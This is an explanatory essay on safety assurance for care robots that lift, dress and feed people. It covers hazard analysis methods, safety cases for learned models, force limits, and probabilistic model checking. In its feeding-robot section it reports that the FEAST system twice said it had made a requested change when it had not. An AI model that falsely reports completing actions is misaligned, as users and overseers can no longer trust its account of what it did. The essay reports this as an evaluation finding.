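An ESHA analysis goes through the following steps:

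1. Divide everything the robot could sense into background features, objects and agents. Background features include floors and ambient conditions such as light. Objects are sorted by shape and by whether they can move. Agents move with a purpose, and may be machines, other robots, animals or people.
2. For each category, name the examples that could plausibly turn up in the intended setting, whether or not they have anything to do with the task.
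3. Describe what normally happens when the robot meets each one, and how that encounter could go wrong.
4. Write down the harm that could follow.
5. Propose a measure that removes the hazard or makes it less likely. This becomes a safety requirement.

The worksheet for Amy's living room might include these rows. The phone and the cat come from the project's lists, and the other details are made up as examples.

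| Feature and category | Normal encounter | What could go wrong | Possible harm | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing phone (ambient condition) | Amy ignores it | She lets go with one hand while rising | She twists and falls | Stop lifting when the load on the two handles becomes uneven |
| Cat (animal) | It walks past | Amy stops short, but the robot keeps moving | The robot pulls her off her feet | Never move faster than the user is walking |
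| Edge of a rug (surface) | Amy steps over it | Her foot slides forward as she stands | She falls back against the chair | Check the floor in front of the chair before each lift |

The categories are meant to cover everything, but analysts still have to think of the examples within them, such as a visiting toddler or a confused neighbour who grabs the robot's arm in the "People" category. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, acknowledged that nobody had proved the original categories complete. They planned to rebuild them on a formal classification of everything that can exist or happen. They expected gaps to reappear once analysts applied it to real places, but the analysts would then know where the gaps were.

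There is little evidence so far on how well the method works. In an early trial, four people analysed the robot waiter for less than two hours. They found many hazards but needed help from the method's inventors and left one column of the worksheet unused. Later workshops mostly involved robotics researchers and students, few of whom assessed safety for a living.

Harper and Caleb-Solly stress coverage because they want to support a legal argument. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A maker that relies on this standard has to show that it overlooked no hazard a competent safety engineer would have found, and rejected no measure worth its cost. The maker then doesn't have to prove a very low failure rate by testing. But as Harper and Caleb-Solly concede, a maker could do everything practicable and still have a robot that is too dangerous to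 use.

### Hazards of timing

Even a complete survey of the room would miss hazards that arise between the robot and the person it is holding. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) argued that established methods cannot easily cover tasks with continuous contact, including standing up, at a reasonable cost.

A recent analysis of MammoBot, a research prototype at York, shows what established hazard analysis methods can still find. The robot has two arms that hold women with weak upper bodies in position during breast X-rays, because radiographers cannot do so themselves without being exposed to radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors in the robot's wrists adjust how hard it pushes. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives,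 then analysed it in two ways (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026).

In the first method, SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if each service the robot provides were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. For a robot that helps people stand, "early" means lifting before the user's feet are under them, and "late" means continuing to lift after they have given up. In the second, STPA, analysts look for commands that are unsafe in the circumstances, even if every component works. For example, a radiographer might move on to the next position before the patient is ready.

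Many of the hazards that Stefanakos and colleagues found came from poor timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. The team responded with requirements that make safety depend less on anyone's timing. For example, the robot may move only after the system has confirmed the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved. So far, the team has tried MammoBot on a weighted mannequin and a member of its own staff, so it does not yet know which hazards the analysis missed.

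Stefanakos and colleagues also point out that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design the analysts studied. An adaptive robot may come to differ from that design after it goes into use.

### From a misread movement to a requirement

Suppose Anna starts to rise, feels breathless and sits back down. The care experts named "User wants to sit straight back down" as one of the hazards. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

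A learned model labels her movement 20 times a second as sitting, rising, standing or sitting down. When she reverses direction, the model continues to output "rising" for another 0.3 seconds, so the robot's handles keep moving up and forward while her hips move down and back. Her grip slips, and she falls between the robot and the chair.

The requirement for the whole robot might be that if the user begins to sit back during a rise, the robot shall stop lifting within 0.3 seconds and support her on the way down at her own speed. If the chair is still behind her, this response would also suit a collapse, so the robot would not have to distinguish a user who has changed her mind from one whose knees have given way.

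Braking the arm takes part of the 0.3 seconds, so the model must detect at least 99% of reversals within 0.2 seconds of their start. It must do so for users across the stated range of heights and conditions, and when they wear loose clothing.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor substitute for this requirement, because a model can be more than 99% accurate and still recognise every reversal too late. Suppose a rise takes two seconds, during which the model produces 40 labels. If one rise in 20 includes a reversal, and the model mislabels the first six moments of every reversal, it gets six of 800 labels wrong over 20 rises.

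To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of reversals, the team would need about 300 reversals without a miss. Asking frail people to abandon a stand halfway would be dangerous, and healthy volunteers who do it on cue will probably move more abruptly than Anna. The team could collect reversals more safely by running the model in the background, without letting it control anything, while carers lift residents by hand as usual. If one stand in 20 ended in a reversal, the home of twenty residents described earlier, with 160 stands a day, would yield 300 reversals in about 38 days. Because these would come from only twenty people, the team would have to repeat the exercise in other homes. It would also need closed-loop tests, since people may move differently when they are holding on to a robot.

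A second safeguard can allow the model to miss more reversals. If a simple force limit in the handles stopped the lift in 90% of the cases the model missed, the model could miss 10% of reversals and the robot would still fail to respond to only 1%. About 30 test reversals without a miss would support the 10% limit for the model. The team would have to test the force limit separately and check that it did not fail for the same people as the model, such as very light users who put little load on the handles.

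### The argument for a learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is York's method for turning such evidence into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and provides a template for the argument at each one. The table applies the stages to Anna's robot. Its last column is an inference from how the stages depend on one another.

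| Stage | What engineers have to show | For Anna's robot | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which of the robot's safety requirements depend on the model | Stopping the lift when she sits back | Holds if the robot and its use stay the same |
| Requirements | What the model must achieve, in measurable terms | 99% of reversals within 0.2 seconds | Usually holds |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Recordings of many people, including reversals | New training data need the same checks |
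| Learning | The team trained and tested the model suitably | Choice of model and its internal test results | Must be repeated |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on separate data | Reversals by people who were not in the training data | Must be repeated |
| Deployment | The model still works inside the robot, and the robot copes with its errors | Closed-loop tests, the force limit and monitoring | Tests must be repeated; monitoring continues |

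The hardest questions about a model like CHIRON's would arise at the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. The labels matter too. In an eye disease study they cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists had settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. Physiotherapists might disagree about whether a rise begins when the user leans forward or when their hips leave the seat. If their labels differed by half a second, a 0.2-second requirement would be meaningless.

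The argument is structured as a tree. The top claim is that the model meets its assigned safety requirements in the defined environment. One branch covers how the team developed the model, and the other covers its deployment. Narrower claims support each broader one, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest. An assessor can follow a branch down to find claims that lack evidence. The process takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which works through AMLAS for a car's pedestrian braking system, reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

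Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples before use. Its learning, verification and integration-testing stages all apply to one particular set of parameters, so they assume a frozen policy. A fleet update fits AMLAS if the maker repeats those stages for every release, but online adaptation does not fit. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn by trial and error, but the way a policy was trained does not determine whether it keeps changing afterwards.

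Engineers could include some adaptation in the safety case by limiting it. If CHIRON could adjust only its lifting speed, and only between two fixed values, they could test the slowest and fastest settings and several in between. The safety case would then cover the whole range, and the robot could choose any speed within it for Anna. A robot that retrained its movement recogniser every night would give them no such fixed range to test. Caleb-Solly and colleagues listed how to verify online adaptation among the open safety questions for robots like CHIRON.

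AMLAS is also least developed on the claim that matters most for an adaptive robot, that the model will keep meeting its requirements throughout its working life. Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring of the model's outputs and underlying assumptions, but they refer readers to other guidance for the full argument.

### The argument for the whole robot

AMLAS takes the robot's safety requirements as given. If no one in the workshops had brought up a user who sits back down, the team could complete all six stages and have excellent evidence for requirements that omit this case. York's second method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole machine and its surroundings. When the University of York launched SACE, co-author Richard Hawkins said the assurance process must include the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone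 in it.

SACE has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the robot will stay safe in them and derive its safety requirements. They then examine the design, possible failures and what happens if the robot leaves its intended context, and finally verify the result. In Anna's case, they would need to consider whether her wheelchair's brakes are on, whether her physiotherapist is within reach, and what the robot does if someone wheels it to a ward with lower chairs. The AMLAS argument for the learned model would support one part of the SACE safety case.

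The operating context is the weak point, because nobody can list everything a care robot may meet. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for domains that are complex but known, and *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* calls on engineers to concentrate on the details that matter for safety. A physiotherapy room with one type of chair and a therapist present is fairly easy to define, but Arjun's bedroom is much harder because his family can move the furniture at any time.

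The context also includes staff, and people writing a safety case can easily take their work for granted. Caleb-Solly and colleagues asked who would set up such a robot for each user, check its performance, update it and recalibrate it, and how often. The health professionals they surveyed about training wanted to practise handling emergencies and to learn about the robot's errors, its safe loads and which patients should not use it. If a safety case assumes that someone recalibrates the force sensors every month, but no one at the care home has that job, part of the argument is false as soon as a month is missed.

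### Can a safety case be trusted?

Safety cases were in use long before robots with learned behavior. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had asked makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, to submit safety cases. It also lists criticisms from earlier research: practitioners have too little guidance on building a good argument, the result depends on the regulator's culture, and safety cases deal poorly with uncertainty and are prone to confirmation bias.

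Confirmation bias is the most serious of these for a care robot. The people who write a safety case know its conclusion before they begin, and usually work for the company that needs it. They look for evidence to fill each gap and can easily find some. CHIRON's makers could report 300 reversals without a miss and not mention the six residents they excluded for being unable to follow instructions. Every statement in the safety case would be true, but the document would mislead a home where half the residents have dementia.

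One remedy is to include the doubts in the argument as defeaters, which is what safety engineers call recorded reasons why a claim might be false. For example, a reviewer might challenge the claim that the model detects reversals by recording that no test included anyone with advanced dementia. The makers must then provide evidence, restrict the robot's use or leave the objection unanswered and visible to the regulator. This works best if the reviewer is independent and can delay the launch. If the makers write their own defeaters, they may choose the ones they can answer. The reviewer's skill matters too. The University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards* notes that an analyst's experience significantly affects hazard identification.

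A safety case also goes out of date quickly, because it describes the robot, its users and the building as they were at the time of writing. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes an assurance case that evolves with the system, and argues that some assurance work has to move from development into operation. Its case study is an underwater vehicle, but the idea also applies to robots that help people stand. If CHIRON's safety argument relied on tests with users who weigh between 45 and 100 kg, the software could record how often the robot lifts someone outside that range, and mark the claim as unsupported when this happens.

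Such a system can show that evidence has expired but cannot replace it. Within seconds of a model update, it would mark the verification results as out of date, but the new tests might take 38 days. Until they were finished, the care home would have to keep using the old version, or go back to lifting by hand if the old version had a dangerous fault.

The safety argument can become invalid even if the robot's policy is frozen, because users change. *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*, a call for research papers, asked for more work on people with progressive conditions, whose physical and mental abilities decline while they use a robot. If Arjun has a second stroke, a robot that was safe for him in spring may be dangerous by autumn. Its force sensors could show that it was carrying more of his weight each week, but a therapist would still have to see that record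 and decide whether he should keep using it.

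## Robots that dress and feed people: learned control in contact with the body

A person has fewer ways to back out when a robot is dressing or feeding them than when it is helping them stand. Someone who stands up with CHIRON's help holds two handles and can usually let go, but a sleeve goes all the way round an arm and a fork goes into the mouth. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites American figures showing that 92% of people who live in nursing facilities or receive care at home need help with dressing.

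Dressing a person is difficult for a robot that pulls a sleeve along a fixed path, though this might work on a mannequin. Cloth folds, stretches and catches, and no short list of numbers describes its shape in the way that joint angles describe a robot arm. The sleeve also hides the wearer's arm from the camera as it goes on, so if the wearer bends an elbow slightly, the sleeve can snag while the image hardly changes. People with limited mobility often cannot hold an arm out for long, and the arm may sink, tremble or jerk in a spasm.

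Food is similarly hard to handle. A strawberry sticks in whipped cream, and the same scooping movement brings up less food as a dish changes consistency. Feeding machines date back to the 1970s, but *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed, manually programmed movements limited their adoption and that only two commercial models remain available.

### Training a dressing policy with vision and force

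Hao and colleagues built a robot that pulls one sleeve of a jacket onto a person's arm. It starts with the garment in its gripper and the person's arm within reach. About once a second, the policy receives a cloud of three-dimensional points from a depth camera, each labelled as garment, visible arm or gripper. It returns six numbers that set how far the gripper moves in three directions and turns about three axes.

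The policy was first trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, on many arm poses, body sizes and garments. Its reward increased with the length of arm covered. The simulated arms never moved, because the simulator became unstable when cloth met a moving limb. The policy also received no force readings, since simulators do not model the forces between cloth and skin accurately enough. Training in simulation therefore left out arm movement and force readings, which both matter greatly when dressing a real person.

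To correct this, the researchers ran the policy on eight volunteers aged 21 to 29. Each made eight different arm movements in each of three garments, which gave 192 recorded trials. The recordings then needed scores, and a real jacket has no sensor for how far on it is. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, compared pairs of images and picked the one that showed more progress. Because its answers were unreliable in ambiguous scenes, the researchers added an equal number of labels that simply treated the later image as the better one. They trained a scoring model on both kinds of label and subtracted a penalty for force:

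penalty = 0.1 × min(1, F/8)²

F is the force at the gripper in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). The researchers chose 8 N because 95% of the forces in the recordings were below it. The penalty stops growing at 8 N, so a pull of 17 N receives the same penalty as a pull of 8 N. Hard pulls therefore required a separate safeguard, and in the later human trial a rule ended any attempt in which the force exceeded 18 N.

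Finally, the researchers retrained the policy on the scored recordings, with the force readings as an added input. A small second network converts the force into two numbers, γ and β, for each feature x that the main network computes from the camera's points, and replaces x with γx + β. The policy can therefore respond differently to the same view depending on whether the sleeve is slack or pulling tight.

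*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a robot that used a trained model to predict the force each proposed movement would cause and avoided movements likely to pull too hard. The robot performed well in 240 trials with 10 people, but they kept their arms still. When a person moves their arm, the force depends on where the arm will be next, which is hard to predict.

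### Results of the dressing trial

Twelve volunteers aged 21 to 39 took part in 264 trials. The new policy controlled the robot in 168 of them, and the rest tested the simulation-trained policy and the veto system for comparison. The new policy did not learn during the trials and had not been trained on either jacket. Both jackets had long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch. The measure of success was the share of the arm that the sleeve covered at the end of a trial, which averaged 85% for the whole arm and 74% for the upper arm.

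| Volunteer's movement | Upper arm covered | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 87% | 93% |
| Using a phone | 86% | 92% |
| Receiving a bottle | 84% | 92% |
| Rubbing the nose | 74% | 84% |
| Improvised | 74% | 86% |
| Scratching the head | 73% | 86% |
| Lowering the arm | 40% | 60% |

When volunteers lowered an arm, the sleeve hid almost all of it from the camera. Some also pulled the garment and the gripper down hard. The garments in the training recordings had wide or elastic sleeves, so the training data probably included few pulls like these. In one such failure, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. This weakness matters for care because people's arms sink when they tire. Even in the recording sessions, where all the volunteers were in their twenties, most had tired arms towards the end.

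Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. They rated the new policy above both alternatives, except that they did not rate it significantly higher than the simulation-trained policy for coping with their arm movements, which was the main purpose of the retraining. The comparison involved few trials, so it could have missed a real difference.

The trial gives better evidence about dressing than about safety. If a sleeve stops at the elbow, the attempt gets the same score whether the robot stalled gently or pulled until it reached the 18 N limit. Hao and colleagues do not report the forces in the final trials or how often a trial ended because the robot reached the limit. They estimated force from the robot's joint torques, which gives noisy readings, and they suggest using a dedicated sensor.

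The volunteers' movements were meant to simulate tremors, spasms and shifts in posture, and they did put the volunteers' arms in positions the robot could not anticipate. But in the recording sessions, the researchers asked people to move more slowly than they naturally would, whereas a spasm can be fast and strong. The policy makes about one decision a second, so it may not respond until the worst of a spasm is over. Until then, the person depends on the robot's low-level controller, which lets the robot's arm yield when something pushes against it.

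*Dressing in Motion* (2026), a study of dressing people who move, uses stricter stopping rules. A trial ends if the garment makes invalid contact with the body or the robot stalls for more than five seconds. Participants also rate how freely they could move, which would help show whether the robot succeeded by holding the arm in place.

### Feeding people in their own homes

FEAST, developed mainly at Cornell University, is a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair or a stand. It feeds a person, offers drinks through a straw and holds a soft wiper near the mouth. Jenamani and colleagues first asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want to adjust, and identified 46 kinds of request, 36 of which FEAST can meet. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, while another had to eat slowly because of a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe.

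Engineers wrote each of the robot's skills, such as picking up a bite, as a behaviour tree, a branching plan of small steps with adjustable settings. For example, the speed can be low, medium or high, and the robot can wait between 5 and 100 seconds before it continues by itself. When a user makes a request in ordinary language, a language model translates it into new settings, and a conventional program checks that each value is within its permitted range. Users can also add steps, but only to pause, wait for a gesture or retract the arm, and the arm can retract only from positions the researchers have tested. This is online adaptation within limits that engineers set in advance.

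Other protections are outside the user's control. If the camera detects a face outside the expected area, such as a carer standing behind the user, the robot enters a safe state. When it places food inside the mouth, it switches to a controller that yields to pressure. The fork's holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, even if all the software has failed. However, the break leaves the fork tip in the user's mouth, and the user may be unable to lift a hand to remove it.

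In January 2025, two people each ate three meals at home using the FEAST robotic feeding system. One has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and needs the robot to place food inside his mouth. Both co-authored the paper and had worked with the team since 2022. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Both users said they had more control and independence than with a human carer.

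Researchers stepped in 18 times during the six meals, mostly because of faults in the web interface or the hardware. At the first meal, the user with multiple sclerosis asked the robot to feed them as fast as possible, skip the confirmation screens and bring everything as close to their mouth as it could. FEAST checks each setting against its own range, but Jenamani and colleagues describe no check on whether the fastest speed, the shortest distance and the fewest confirmations are safe together. The closest permitted distance, 7 cm, was still too far for this user, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6 cm. The change was reasonable, but the limit was part of the safety argument. Without a researcher present, a family would have had nobody qualified to change it.

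During another meal, the robot fell while switching controllers just after giving the second user a drink, possibly because of low voltage. The researchers abandoned a separate meal with him after a fall, which they blamed on a voltage drop. That meal is not among the six in the results. They report that the robot remained safe and that they tested it thoroughly before continuing. Restricting what users may personalise does not prevent power faults.

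The language model also misinterpreted requests. When the first user wanted to press a button only after taking a sip, the model applied the change to food and wiping too, and the user needed several more attempts to correct it. When the second user asked to remove the confirmation pages, a missing letter turned "stop" into "top", and the system switched the pages on. In a separate evaluation, an occupational therapist asked the robot to deliver food without waiting for a signal, and FEAST twice reported that it had made the change when it had not.

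The range checks limited the effects of such errors. For example, the system rejected the therapist's request to bring the wiper within 3 cm of the face. But the users also kept the meals going by noticing mistakes and working around them. When the robot failed to deliver a bite and returned to the plate with the food still on the fork, they told it to skewer an empty spot and try again. A person with dementia probably could not do this. The evaluation also did not count coughing or choking, although care professionals in the Dutch focus groups had named choking as a danger.

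### How hard a factory robot may press

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may press on a person were written for factories. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots (those that share a workspace with people), gives maximum forces and pressures for different regions of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robot installations, adopted these limits unchanged.

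A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, explains that sharp edges concentrate force on a small area, so even a small force can produce high pressure. A padded surface may produce little pressure but still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

Many of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a University of Mainz study, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. A machine pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, increasing the force until it became painful. At the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 N, but the most sensitive tenth of participants felt pain at 9 N or less. At the pad of the index finger, the corresponding values were 58 N and 35 N. For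 contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the force of a sustained contact. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has run further pain studies, described most of these limits as provisional.

Engineers convert a force limit F into a speed limit by modelling a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective mass of the robot, m(R), and that of the body part, m(H), and the spring is the tissue, with stiffness k. The tissue is compressed most when both masses are moving at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then is stored in the spring, and it must not exceed F²/(2k). The highest permitted speed is therefore

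v = F × √[(1/m(R) + 1/m(H)) / k].

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 6 kg hits a forearm, and the force limit is 120 N. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, and DGUV's guidance uses a stiffness of 40,000 N/m. The robot could then move at up to about 0.49 metres a second. If the arm cannot move away, its effective mass is practically infinite, and the speed limit halves to about 0.24 metres a second.

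Zanella and colleagues note that the specification does not explicitly include this clamped case in its collision model. The case is common in care because a resident's arm may be resting against a mattress. The resident may also have a contracture, a lasting shortening of muscle or other tissue that prevents a joint from moving freely.

### Whether the limits protect frail people

The limits do not officially apply to care. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments from ISO 10218-2, and other standards cover personal care robots. Designers may still use the limits, since ISO (2016) says the principles of ISO/TS 15066 may be useful in other areas of robotics. FEAST's developers cite the robot arm's user guide as evidence that the arm complies with that specification. But as Zanella and colleagues explain, under the 2025 standard only an application, not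 a robot by itself, can count as collaborative. Evidence that an arm is acceptable for packing boxes therefore does not show that it can safely put a fork in someone's mouth.

The dressing robot's 18 N limit appears cautious for a healthy arm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), an unpublished draft that has gone back to its committee, proposes a maximum of 22 N for sustained contact, however many times a day it happens. The face is more sensitive, and a force of 18 N on the chewing muscle would have hurt more than half of the Mainz volunteers. A dressing robot's gripper may come close to the face when someone scratches their head.

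Existing safety guidance is even less applicable to feeding robots. DGUV's guidance for factory designers is to prevent contact with the head and never to allow contact with sensitive areas such as the eyes or larynx. The ISO draft excludes all contact above the shoulders. Neither document includes a limit for a utensil inside the mouth.

A pain threshold may be the wrong kind of limit for fragile skin. It prevents injury only if pain comes first. That was generally true in the Mainz tests, where 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises, but very thin skin may tear before the person feels much pain. A sleeve also drags along the skin, while the Mainz probe pressed into it. Because sliding contact includes a sideways force, the ISO draft puts it in a separate group.

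The limits apply to pressure on tissue rather than the turning force on a joint, so a contracture creates a problem they don't cover. A pull of 18 N at the wrist, 28 cm from the elbow, can produce a torque of about 5 newton metres at the elbow. A healthy arm can move with the pull, but an elbow stiffened by a contracture cannot, so the load goes into the shortened tissue and the bones. *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists osteoporosis, which weakens bones, among the common problems of frail older people.

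Zhao and colleagues also describe how such people become less able to express their needs. The Mainz thresholds depend on volunteers recognising and reporting pain. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing in the arm, and someone with advanced dementia may be in pain but unable to say so. The dressing trial's rule that the robot would stop whenever the participant asked would not protect either of them.

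Researchers in Mainz found that age had little effect on pain thresholds and that differences between individuals mattered much more, which supports wider use of the limits. A healthy 80-year-old might therefore tolerate about as much pressure as a factory worker. But the oldest participant was 66, and DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". More studies of the same kind would not provide the missing data on older and sick people. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, for example, describes a later study of adults under 60 that excluded people with stroke, diabetes, and diseases of the nerves, muscles or bones.

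Setting limits for each person may work better. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that any safety claim specify the intended users, the task, the environment and the permitted kinds of contact. A physiotherapist could measure how far a resident's elbow moves comfortably and set the robot's force limit accordingly.

However, lowering the limit to 8 N might make a robot stop repeatedly, sometimes with the resident's arm stuck halfway down a sleeve. In the recordings used to train the dressing policy, about one force reading in 20 exceeded 8 N, or an average of four in a trial of 80 steps. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) also criticises fixed limits and calls for tests on a simulated body with soft tissue and joints that respond passively. Such tests could help engineers find a workable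 limit, but making the simulated body realistic would require measurements from frail people.

### Healthy volunteers as a first stage

Hao and colleagues do not report that any of their participants had a mobility impairment, and all were under 40. It makes sense to start with such people because they can give consent, say when something hurts and pull away. A sleeve that catches on an elbow is also less likely to injure a healthy 25-year-old than someone with brittle bones. *Wearing A Coat* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot that puts both sleeves of a coat on a person, adds an even safer stage by testing the robot on a dummy first.

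Tests of feeding robots can begin with healthy volunteers and move on to people with motor impairments. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports about 2,000 feeding attempts with nine able-bodied participants. Nine people with motor impairments also tested the robot, and one man with such an impairment used it in his own home in California. Advanced Science News reports that 13 people with various mobility problems tested an earlier Cornell feeding system at three sites, including a home. *WAFFLE* (2025), which uses wearable sensors to estimate when a diner is ready for the next bite, includes a second evaluation with two people who have motor impairments. Even so, Nanavati (2025) notes in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that most research in this field still tests parts of a system in a controlled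 laboratory.

The argument for testing on healthy volunteers is weaker when no later stage of testing follows. Some findings from these volunteers apply to care, such as how narrow sleeves catch and when the camera loses sight of the arm, but the amount of force they can tolerate does not. In the dressing study, healthy volunteers also provided the data for retraining the policy, so it learned from the strength and speed of eight people in their twenties. A larger trial with similar people would not show how this policy handles an arm that cannot straighten.

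Feeding robots may have reached their intended users sooner because many of those users can direct the robot, refuse a bite and press a stop button. These abilities make their participation safer but limit the evidence to people who have them. FEAST's two users also knew the system unusually well. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with people who were not involved in its development.

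Researchers could add several stages of testing between trials with healthy adults and trials with the frailest residents. To test FEAST's gesture recognition, three people without impairments wore restraint bands in a wheelchair, and an occupational therapist checked how realistically they imitated limited movement. The same method could show how a dressing robot handles a stiff arm, though not how much force would injure one. To learn which forces cause no distress or marks on the skin, carers could dress residents by hand as usual, using a sleeve fitted with force sensors.

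The first residents to try the robot could then be those who can speak for themselves, with the force limit set low and a physiotherapist holding the stop button. Even if the robot dressed twelve of them without an injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate would still be 22%.

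## Care robots whose learning is limited by a checked plan

Trials with frail people produce evidence slowly, and a robot that adapts during use may change faster than anyone can test it. Some engineers therefore let the robot learn which action, route or setting works best, but restrict its choices to options that a separate method has checked. FEAST's fixed ranges for speed and distance are a simple example. Other systems recalculate the acceptable options while the robot is working.

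Training a policy on safe behaviour is not enough to make it safe. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward, so a policy can score well on average and still occasionally break a safety rule. In *CarryOn* (2026), a learned policy with extra training on 19,664 demonstrations of safe movement still committed a safety violation in 52.6% of simulated obstacle-avoidance episodes. The researchers also built a shield, a runtime monitor that checks movements geometrically before the robot makes them. They tested it on a real robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When they added an obstacle, the robot touched it in all 20 runs without the shield and in none of 20 with it. However, 20 runs without contact are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and an obstacle on a table is much easier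 to model than a person.

### Calculating the chance of a collision

Many of these checks use a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions with uncertain results. An MDP lists the states the robot and its surroundings can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. It may also include rewards or penalties. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

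Probabilistic model checking is a way to calculate how likely such a model is to meet a requirement. Engineers write the requirement as a formula, for example

P≥0.99 [ no collision U delivered ],

where U stands for "until". The formula requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot completes its delivery without a collision. A program called a model checker then works out the probability from all the paths through the model, including rare ones that a simulation might never produce. Several care-robot projects use a model checker called PRISM. As *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) points out for robots in manufacturing, the results can serve as evidence in a safety case.

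A small invented example shows what the calculation involves. A robot carries laundry through the living room where a resident spends her day. Each time it tries to cross, she gets up and steps into its path with probability p. The robot stops in time in 95% of these encounters, returns to the doorway and tries again. In the other 5%, it hits her. If x is the probability of delivering the laundry without hitting her, then

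x = (1 − p) + 0.95 × p × x, which gives x = (1 − p) / (1 − 0.95p).

The robot can also take a longer route along the hallway, where it meets the resident less often. One week, her medication changes and she begins to pace.

| Route | Resident's behaviour | p | Chance of no collision | Meets 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | Mostly sitting | 0.10 | 0.994 | Yes |
| Hallway | Mostly sitting | 0.05 | 0.997 | Yes |
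| Living room | Pacing | 0.40 | 0.968 | No |
| Hallway | Pacing | 0.15 | 0.991 | Yes |

While she mostly sits, both routes pass the check, and a learned policy can choose between them, perhaps by avoiding the living room during her favourite programme. Once she starts pacing, the robot has to recompute its plan and use the hallway. Solving the formula for p shows that the living-room route is acceptable only while p is at most 0.168, so the robot only has to compare its latest estimate of p with that limit.

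The calculation also reduces the amount of testing. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of trips are free of collisions, engineers would need about 300 clean trips. To show with the same confidence that the robot stops in time in at least 95% of encounters, they would need only 59 clean encounters, which they could stage with a padded dummy. They would still have to measure p in the resident's home. Errors in either input can change the result. If the robot actually stops in time in only 90% of encounters, x drops to 0.989 and the living-room route fails even while she mostly sits.

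A requirement that each trip have at least a 0.99 chance of avoiding a collision also allows repeated collisions. With a 0.994 chance per trip and ten trips a day, the robot would hit the resident about once every 18 days.

### Planning a route around a person

Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, used model checking to choose routes for a simulated robot that patrols a home to check on a frail person. They represented the home as 30 locations joined by paths. Each path has a length and a risk level, which stands for the probabilities that the robot gets through, stays where it is for the moment, or fails and ends its mission. The planner finds the shortest route and the route with the highest chance of success. The model checker PRISM then calculates the chance of success for both, and the robot takes the better one. The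 planner adapts by changing the route during the mission, but it does not learn.

The planner assumes that the person will take the shortest path to their destination, and assigns a higher risk to any robot route where the two might meet. In one example, the robot's planned route had a 97% chance of success until the planner predicted that the person would cross it. The chance then dropped to 40%, and the planner found a detour with about a 96% chance of success. The 40% depends on how much risk the researchers chose to add for a nearby person, so it is not a measured collision rate.

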